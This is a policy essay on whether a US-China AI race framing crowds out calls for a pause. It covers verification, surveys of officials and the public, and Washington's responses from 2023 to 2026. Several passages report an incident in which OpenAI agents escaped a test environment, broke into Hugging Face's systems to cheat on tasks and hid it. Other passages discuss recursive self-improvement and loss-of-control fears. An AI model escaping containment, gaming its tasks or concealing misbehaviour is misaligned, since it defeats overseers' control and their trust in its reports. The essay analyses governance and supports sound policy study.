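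Deterrence is the sovereignty framing without a treaty. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see some promise in deterrence but doubt that it could do more than slow AI down. They also warn that if laboratories become hard to hack, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow the technology. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is an aggressive rival, but it is a much weaker answer to an AI system that nobody can shut down.

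### Can each side check the other?

Verification matters in both versions of the worked example, for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to cheat because cheating unnoticed raises its payoff from 3 to 3.75. If its rival notices and starts racing too, that payoff falls to 1.375, so quick detection can make an agreement worth keeping. In the assurance game, neither state wants to cheat, but each needs evidence that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own games, where a country always accelerates if it believes its rival will.

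Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks could be far from perfect because both states would strongly prefer restraint to a race. Two entries in their illustrative table seem to be swapped, because the printed version makes restraint the best choice even against a racing rival. With the entries corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This threshold is low because the payoffs make mutual restraint ten times as good as a mutual race. The threshold in the worked example was 82%, so how good the checks have to be depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is.

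Inspectors have to see enough to prove that a state is complying without learning its military secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary civilian work and little else depends on it. AI in general doesn't meet these conditions, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy yet relies on its product. States could reduce the risk to their secrets by keeping these sites apart from military computing. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips would provide further checks. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest updating the software inside AI chips so the chips report their location.

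No government has yet had to rely on these proposals to trust a rival, and they could become less useful with time. Katzke and Futerman concede that large data centres would no longer reveal a project if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A verified pause would then give researchers time to solve the control problem, but it could not last indefinitely.

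The chip export controls that best protect the American lead today may also make a mutual pause harder to verify later. Ding warns that tighter controls make cooperation with China harder, which would be especially harmful if checks built into chips turned out to be useful. He also thinks the controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips, and an American location tag would not help find those.

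Some cooperation needs no inspectors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends that countries share methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

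## What security professionals and the public say in surveys

Officials' willingness to accept limits on AI depends partly on how dangerous they think it is, which we can't learn from a game model. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national-security professionals about this between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results that September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They knew of no earlier public data on what the national-security community thinks about advanced AI.

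### Who answered

Most respondents (87%) had served or were still serving in the US government, and half of these had at least ten years' experience. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Pentagon, and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. They count as security elites, and some may belong to the enabling audience. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many still serve, so readers cannot tell who can authorise a policy and who can only recommend one.

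The respondents were not typical of their profession. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and their referrals, and offered each $150 to complete the survey. Of those who completed it, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, though a partner can still influence the choice of questions.

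At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said the survey had closed just before the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Some respondents may have become more worried since.

### How much they fear losing control

IST has paraphrased its questions without printing the questionnaire, so their exact wording is unknown. The main results are as follows.

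| Question, as IST paraphrases it | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
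| What is the right balance between speed and safety? | 32% favoured safety, 38% a balance and 29% speed |
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the US and China? | 54% said it would increase the risk, 7% that it would reduce it; 27% were uncertain |
| Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% said yes and 10% no; 17% were uncertain |

The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance of AI outside human control by 2036, but only a quarter of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Many respondents probably took "outside human control" to mean something milder than a superintelligence that no government can shut down. The phrase also covers an AI agent that escapes from a test for a few hours. The answers were so far apart that respondents may have understood it quite differently.

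At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which overstates the median response of 33%.

Respondents also worried more about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. Asked to rank AI's threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, while 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. That ranking fits Wæver's account of a field built around rival states. Among military risks, however, respondents ranked highest the danger that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' control. That danger is closer to the sovereignty framing, although systems far short of superintelligence could cause it.

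IST reports that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they think society should accept, but only 56 people gave usable answers to both. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The answers don't show whether the 16% think the risk is too high, so only the 45%, or about 25 people, clearly do. The foreword nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents". Still, those 25 security professionals would be obvious people to approach for a coalition.

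### Do those who fear it want to slow down?

The coalition claim holds only if fear of losing control of AI makes officials want restraint. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report whether the respondents who feared this most also favoured slower development. They report the answers to each question separately, and none of their results concerns a pause.

The published totals set some limits on the answer. Of the respondents, 87% saw at least a 10% chance of AI outside human control, and 32% favoured safety over speed. If the same people answered both questions, at most 37% of those who saw that chance favoured safety, and most chose a balance or speed instead. A 10% chance is a low threshold for counting someone as worried, though. Half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or more, and anywhere from none to nearly two-thirds of them could have favoured safety. IST could settle the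 question by publishing a table that breaks down the answers to one question by the answers to the other.

The middle option is also ambiguous. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully share their users' goals. Someone who wants a balance may therefore want to move more slowly than that policy does. The foreword overstates the result when it says respondents tilt towards caution, because 32% and 29% differ by about three people. If the sample does overrepresent people who worry about AI, such an even split weakens the coalition claim.

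*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down and banning some kinds of it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar link between perceived risk and support for regulation across seven countries, including the United States and China. These correlations do not show that making people more afraid would change their policy views. They also may not apply to security officials, who have options that most citizens never consider, such as building the system first.

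### Limits on use and limits on development

Respondents agreed much more about what armed forces should not do with AI than about how fast anyone should develop it. Almost all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate into war between states (70%), carry out cyber operations autonomously (67%) or kill without human authorisation (56%). These limits protect human authority over the use of force, which the sovereignty framing appeals to, but they would not stop a government from training a superintelligence.

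IST came closest to asking about limits on development when it asked which kind of AI system to prioritise. Only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the combination most like superintelligence, compared with 28% for each type with only one of those features. This suggests some discomfort with the leading laboratories' goal, but declining to prioritise a system is a much weaker position than wanting to ban it.

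Most respondents expected AI to make escalation with China more likely, but most also wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons. However, only 44% thought international coordination would effectively reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest share for any of the measures, while about three-quarters had confidence in testing AI models. In written answers, some respondents stressed winning the competition, and others wanted to put more resources into arms control even if the United States lost some capability.

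Overall, respondents seem to treat AI more as a risk in Corry's sense, something to manage with tests and safeguards, than as a threat to stop.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank based in New York, surveyed foreign-policy experts at almost the same time. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR invited its own members and people at partner institutes abroad, so this was not a random sample either. Among those who gave their details, only 12% worked in national government and 41% were 65 or older. CFR's respondents are probably less involved in current decisions than IST's.

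In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR mostly asked experts for predictions about 2035. It asked nothing about pausing or slowing AI, or about superintelligence. In the closest item, respondents ranked four sources of escalation, one of which was autonomous weapons without adequate human control. The survey therefore cannot show whether these experts accept either catastrophe framing.

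The experts surveyed expected little from governments. More than 80% thought international rules on AI would be more fragmented than coherent, and just 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Many of these experts evidently think very successful companies could weaken the state even without runaway AI. That worry could lead governments to take over AI laboratories as easily as to slow them down.

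More than 70% of respondents to a CFR survey of experts said that a serious accident would make international rules more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal present this as showing that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. But CFR had asked how much each of several events would matter if it happened, not how likely it was, and a binding treaty scored about as high as an accident. Respondents also saw a US-China agreement as the most likely route to binding global rules, but CFR had told them to assume that such rules would emerge, so this result does not show that they expect them.

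More than 60% also thought a serious accident would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. If they are right, an accident could strengthen both international rules and the few governments or companies that control the technology.

### Experiments with race and catastrophe messages

Unlike these surveys, an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different messages and compares their answers can show whether a framing changes anyone's mind. Few such experiments on AI rivalry seem to exist. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 GovAI report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes one with 2,000 Americans.

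All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second group read a short news article in which a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two groups read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these groups also read a quotation from Elon Musk, and the other read one from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it lost some of its advantages as a result.

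Only the article with Musk's warning had a detectable effect, reducing support for military investment. The chapter reports a 27% reduction, but the executive summary says the message "slightly decreases" support, so the 27% is probably a change in the average score, not in the share of people who agreed. The nationalist and common-humanity messages had no detectable effect on either answer.

The nationalist message may have failed because every group, including the comparison group, had already read about an arms race. The experiment therefore tested a stronger race message against a weaker one, so it provides little evidence of the race framing's full effect. If a practical warning about war works better than an appeal to humanity, that would support the idea behind the sovereignty framing. The experiment cannot establish that it does, because the two articles also quoted different people,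 and GovAI does not report whether the difference between their effects was larger than chance would produce.

In the experiment, wanting to compete and wanting to cooperate were almost unrelated. GovAI reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where −1 would mean that people treated them as complete opposites. Among those who had read Musk's warning, the correlation was −0.12, which is still weak. For most of these Americans, then, the race framing did not displace support for cooperation.

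This evidence does not settle the two claims about Washington. The participants were members of the public who answered before ChatGPT existed, the catastrophe in the messages was war rather than loss of control, and nobody asked them about a pause. A proper test would randomly assign each official the race, sovereignty or humanity message, then ask about both a unilateral pause and a verified mutual one. It would also need many more officials than IST reached, because with 111 people in three groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more.

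### What the public says about racing and slowing down

Polls of the public are far more common than polls of security professionals, but they are a poor guide to what elites think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, but a year later only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

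The answers also depend heavily on the wording. The table below draws on a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
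|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
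| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority in favour |

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban, which amounts to a pause, fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most voters seem to want somebody to control AI, and to accept a pause mainly when they are offered no other way to do it. The 82% who would delay smarter-than-human AI were offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

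Change Research's question is the most direct test of the race framing because it includes the risk of losing the lead to China. Most voters accepted that risk in exchange for stricter rules, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were. The result does not show that voters would accept the same risk for a pause. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations.

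Many Americans nevertheless care about leading in AI. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI important. Among the public as a whole, 43% called it extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support, but RAND used a scale from 0 to 10, so the results are not directly comparable.

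People who want their country to lead in AI may still want other countries to share in governing it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and strongly disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance. But they preferred AI to be governed by multinational bodies and by partnerships between governments and companies.

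Pollsters seldom distinguish a unilateral pause from a mutual one. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, provides limited evidence on the difference. Some conservative men in its message tests worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

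## How Washington answered calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, American officials received requests to slow AI down. Their answers are a test of the claim that the race framing pushes aside demands for a pause. The claim holds only if the same officials would have been more willing to agree if the American lead over China had not been at stake.

### From the pause letter to the AI Action Plan

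In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They used the humanity framing and warned that people could lose control of their civilisation.

Some people answered as the displacement claim predicts. In May 2023 John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a defence conference that he did not favour a six-month pause because adversaries abroad would not stop. Dario Amodei gave Congress a similar reason that summer. The Biden administration did not order a pause, but it did respond to the worry behind the letter. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and in October Biden's executive order required developers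 of the largest new models to report their training plans and safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and so used a security power for oversight. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei later gave another reason for rejecting the 2023 proposal. He argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may well have believed both things all along. But if one person can give two quite different reasons for rejecting the same proposal, the reason an official gives in public is weak evidence of what decided the matter.

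The next request, in the opposite direction, came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, with long-term government contracts for the leading AI companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. In Floyd's terms this was a securitizing request, since the commission can only advise. By the following summer Congress had not created the programme. The race framing had therefore failed to produce the emergency measure that its own supporters wanted. This is a reason not to credit it with every failure to enact a pause, since Congress is slow to act on either kind of warning.

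Under Trump the race framing became official policy. The U.S. federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, set out to remove regulation, build data centres and export American AI. It also recommended research into how models work and how to control them. The plan said that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular answer, and that this is an obstacle to using AI in defence. This is a clear case of the race framing absorbing concerns about safety. But the plan was not an answer to any particular demand for a pause, so it shows the administration's starting position and little about whether one framing displaced the other.

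### What the laboratories asked for in 2026

In 2026 the requests came from the people who build the most advanced systems. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The number later reached 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories believed that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it.

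The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this request, because the signatories did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

The signatories had also anticipated the objection about China. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted an international effort. An official worried only about the American lead should have found this easy to accept, because designing a way to verify a slowdown does not shrink that lead.

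The statement came out soon after a serious incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to help screen foreign investments for security risks at the Treasury, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid their misbehaviour. The damage was small, but Martin says OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology.

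The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for publishing his essay on 11 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

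Amodei did not propose to stop training. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time to make them safe, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's and check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
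- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. This is harder to guarantee than he suggests. If all the American laboratories slow down together, they don't fall behind each other, but they lose ground to Chinese laboratories unless those slow down too. The usual objection about China therefore applies to the second step, and only the third step addresses it.

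Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also agreed, and Martin reports that the leaders of Google's AI work did so within 24 hours. The heads of these companies had seldom agreed in public before.

### Trump's reply

President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, the day before the essay appeared. On 13 September, when reporters in Ireland asked about the proposed slowdown, he said the United States was ahead of China, he wanted to keep it that way, and "whoever wins with AI wins". According to Stanciuc, in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), he conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" bringing up things that would not happen.

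Trump was blunter online the next day. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) describes a series of posts in which he called the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ. He added that restrictions on American companies would only help Chinese ones. He also accused Amodei of posing as "a perfect little angel" and called the protests against data centres a conspiracy against American companies.

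Trump had argued both that slowing down would hand the lead to China and that the danger was a hoax. Either reason would have been enough to reject restraint. If the danger is a hoax, the United States gains nothing by slowing down, even without a Chinese rival. In the game described earlier, an official who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero does best by racing whatever the rival does. Trump's remarks are therefore consistent with the race framing displacing restraint, but also with his simply not believing the warnings.

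The two reasons may be connected, because a president who has made American dominance in AI part of his legacy has a motive to disbelieve a warning that would require him to slow down. The race framing would then work indirectly, by making the danger harder for him to accept. This is plausible, but nothing Trump said in September can confirm it.

Trump also answered as if the United States alone would hold back, although the July signatories had asked for an international effort and Amodei's plan ended with coordination between governments. I think this is the clearest effect of the race framing in the September exchange. The framing makes every proposal for restraint sound unilateral, and therefore much easier to reject.

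### The dispute over antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer customers, so companies that agreed to hold back better models might break it even if they did so for safety. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that ten days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of their paying subscribers.

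David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline AI through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, rather than through government approval. Sacks no longer held the post and could not himself refuse the exemption they had requested, but the administration took a similar line, calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

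None of these objections depends on China. Someone who thought each month of delay helped Beijing would be unlikely to invite American companies to delay. Perhaps Sacks expected them not to. Bolt's Townhall headline, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), interprets his remark that way. Even so, his argument was about the companies' motives.

Critics who have little else in common with the administration shared this distrust. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone down. Karpf also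 objects to leaving the industry to police itself.

Sacks was right that any one company may slow down without permission, but he did not address how hard it is for companies to slow down together. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. American officials say roughly the same about China as the two companies say about each other.

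An exemption would let the companies make that promise to one another. Congress could also set the limit itself, without any agreement among competitors, so someone could reject the exemption and still want restraint. The administration wanted neither the exemption nor a legal limit, which suggests that worries about a cartel were not its only reason for rejecting the exemption. The question of the exemption remained open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing law already allows this kind of safety cooperation or whether it needs special protection.

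### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, 15 days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

1. Controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking into other systems.
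2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It leaves room for later laws.

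The accord counts against a strong version of the displacement claim, in which the race framing keeps loss of control off the agenda. A president who spoke constantly of beating China had signed a document about AI systems that do things their makers did not intend. It is less clear that the accord weakened the race framing much. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Amodei called the accord only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Fixing the faults that auditors find could take a company some time, but no signatory promised to train its next model later or more slowly. In Corry's terms, the White House was treating AI as a risk to manage, which the climate case had suggested was the most likely outcome.

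The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI earlier that month. The new name could be awkward for campaigners who want to prohibit only superintelligence in the older sense, because people could easily mistake such a ban for a ban on all AI. There is no sign that Trump intended this.

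On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, lists three other members: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

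Advocates of the sovereignty framing want security officials to take responsibility for advanced AI, and the president had now put one such official in charge. But he described the job as keeping America ahead in "Super Intelligence" and protecting the interests of Americans, and did not mention systems that escape control. On Floyd's test this looks like a modest success for the race framing, since the president changed how the government works and gave keeping America's lead as his reason. It was hardly an emergency measure, because the task force was also to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, as an ordinary policy committee might.

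### Guardrails, chips and a delayed training run

Trump's tone had softened further by November. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

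He had already said in Ireland that guardrails were possible, so the change is smaller than the contrast with "hoax" suggests. But he was now using China to make a different argument. In September he cited it as a reason to dismiss the people who raised the danger, while in November he cited it as a limit on how much the government could do about a danger he seemed to accept, at least in part.

Also on 19 November, a new export rule took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such chips abroad.

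The same administration adopted the chip rule and the accord within two months of each other. It issued a binding rule with licences to address the threat from China, but asked for signatures to address the threat of AI that gets out of its makers' control. A general dislike of regulation cannot explain that difference, which seems to me the best evidence from 2026 that the race framing matters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because export law was ready to use, while a limit on training would probably need a new statute. The chip rule also mainly affects data-centre operators and their Chinese customers, whereas a limit on training would affect the American companies behind much of the country's investment.

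If Moonshot's forecast is right, the rule will also lengthen the American lead, leaving more room to slow down later. Amodei's plan combines pacing with export controls.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Sacks was right that a company could slow down without Washington's permission, but one company's delay achieves very little while its rivals carry on.

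*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay with the announcement, also outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the most advanced AI generally. The law would go well beyond the accord because it would be compulsory and would restrict development itself.

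OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only when a developer shows adequate safeguards, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would measure ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. At that point the White House had not accepted that there should be a limit.

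### Did the race framing push restraint aside?

The table compares the main requests, including one from people who wanted to beat China, and also covers one measure the government took against China.

| Request or measure | Part that China played | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | A reason to refuse, for a Pentagon official among others | Voluntary commitments, then reporting duties that Trump revoked |
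| "Manhattan Project" for AGI, 2024 | The whole case for it | No programme by the following summer |
| Slower development, September 2026 | A reason to refuse, along with disbelief in the danger | A voluntary accord on controls and audits |
| Antitrust exemption, September 2026 | Little; critics distrusted the companies | Dismissed the request as "moat-digging" |
| Licences for remote access to chips, November 2026 | The threat itself | A binding rule |

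Officials used the race framing in most of these cases, but several other explanations fit the refusals about as well.

One possible reason for the refusal is money. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace and the president refused, so the familiar account of AI companies using their money to avoid restraint does not easily explain his decision. But a slowdown would also cost chipmakers, data-centre builders and investors money, and they have less reason to want one. The laboratories' own interests were mixed. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of existential risks to humanity.

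AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Trump had already rejected the warnings on a Thursday and again on a Sunday, before the markets opened on Monday 14 September. He was therefore not reacting to that fall, though he may have feared one. Investors later seemed untroubled by a small delay. According to *Fortune*, Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price four days after the company postponed its training run, although many other things could have moved the price.

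Dislike of regulation explains the form of the government's response better than the race with China does. An audit takes the same amount of engineers' time whether it is voluntary or compulsory, so officials who worried only about speed would have had little reason to care which it was. But Trump accepted outside audits only as long as no law required them, and Sacks preferred lawsuits after the event to approval beforehand. Dislike of regulation explains the accord very well, though it cannot explain the chip rule.

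The displacement claim fits the softer tone of the autumn less well. Trump talked about beating China throughout, so the race framing cannot have changed his position between the "hoax" post and the accord. More reports of agents breaking into outside systems appeared in those weeks, and on the day of the accord *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings. The midterm elections were near, and some of Trump's allies disagreed with him about data centres. Vivek Ramaswamy and Mike Rogers, Republican candidates in Ohio and Michigan, had supported moratoriums on building them. Any of these could have changed his position. Other parts of the government also asked for narrower restraint. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly asked two laboratories to pause codebreaking research.

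A weaker form of the claim still holds. The race framing seems to limit how far restraint can go, but it does not prevent restraint altogether. Between the first refusal and early December 2026, the administration accepted audits, board committees and talk of guardrails, but adopted nothing that would oblige an American company to train its next model later than planned. Trump's condition in November, that guardrails must not leave the country far behind China, closely matches that limit. However, people who doubt the danger or dislike regulation would probably set the limit in much the same place.

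The race framing may have influenced the people asking for restraint more than the people refusing it. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The employees did not call for a pause in their statement either. By 2026, the most prominent people in the industry who feared losing control of AI were asking for pacing instead of a pause, partly out of concern about China, so Trump never had to argue with them about one.

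## How China frames AI risk, and its talks with the United States

Trump answered the calls for restraint in September 2026 as if only the United States would slow down. Advocates of a mutual slowdown have to persuade Beijing as well as Washington. If every general in the Pentagon accepted the sovereignty framing but nobody in Beijing did, the United States could only slow down alone, threaten Chinese projects or speed up. Chinese leaders also have their own security concerns about AI, some of which have little to do with systems that escape control.

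### Security talk for a domestic audience

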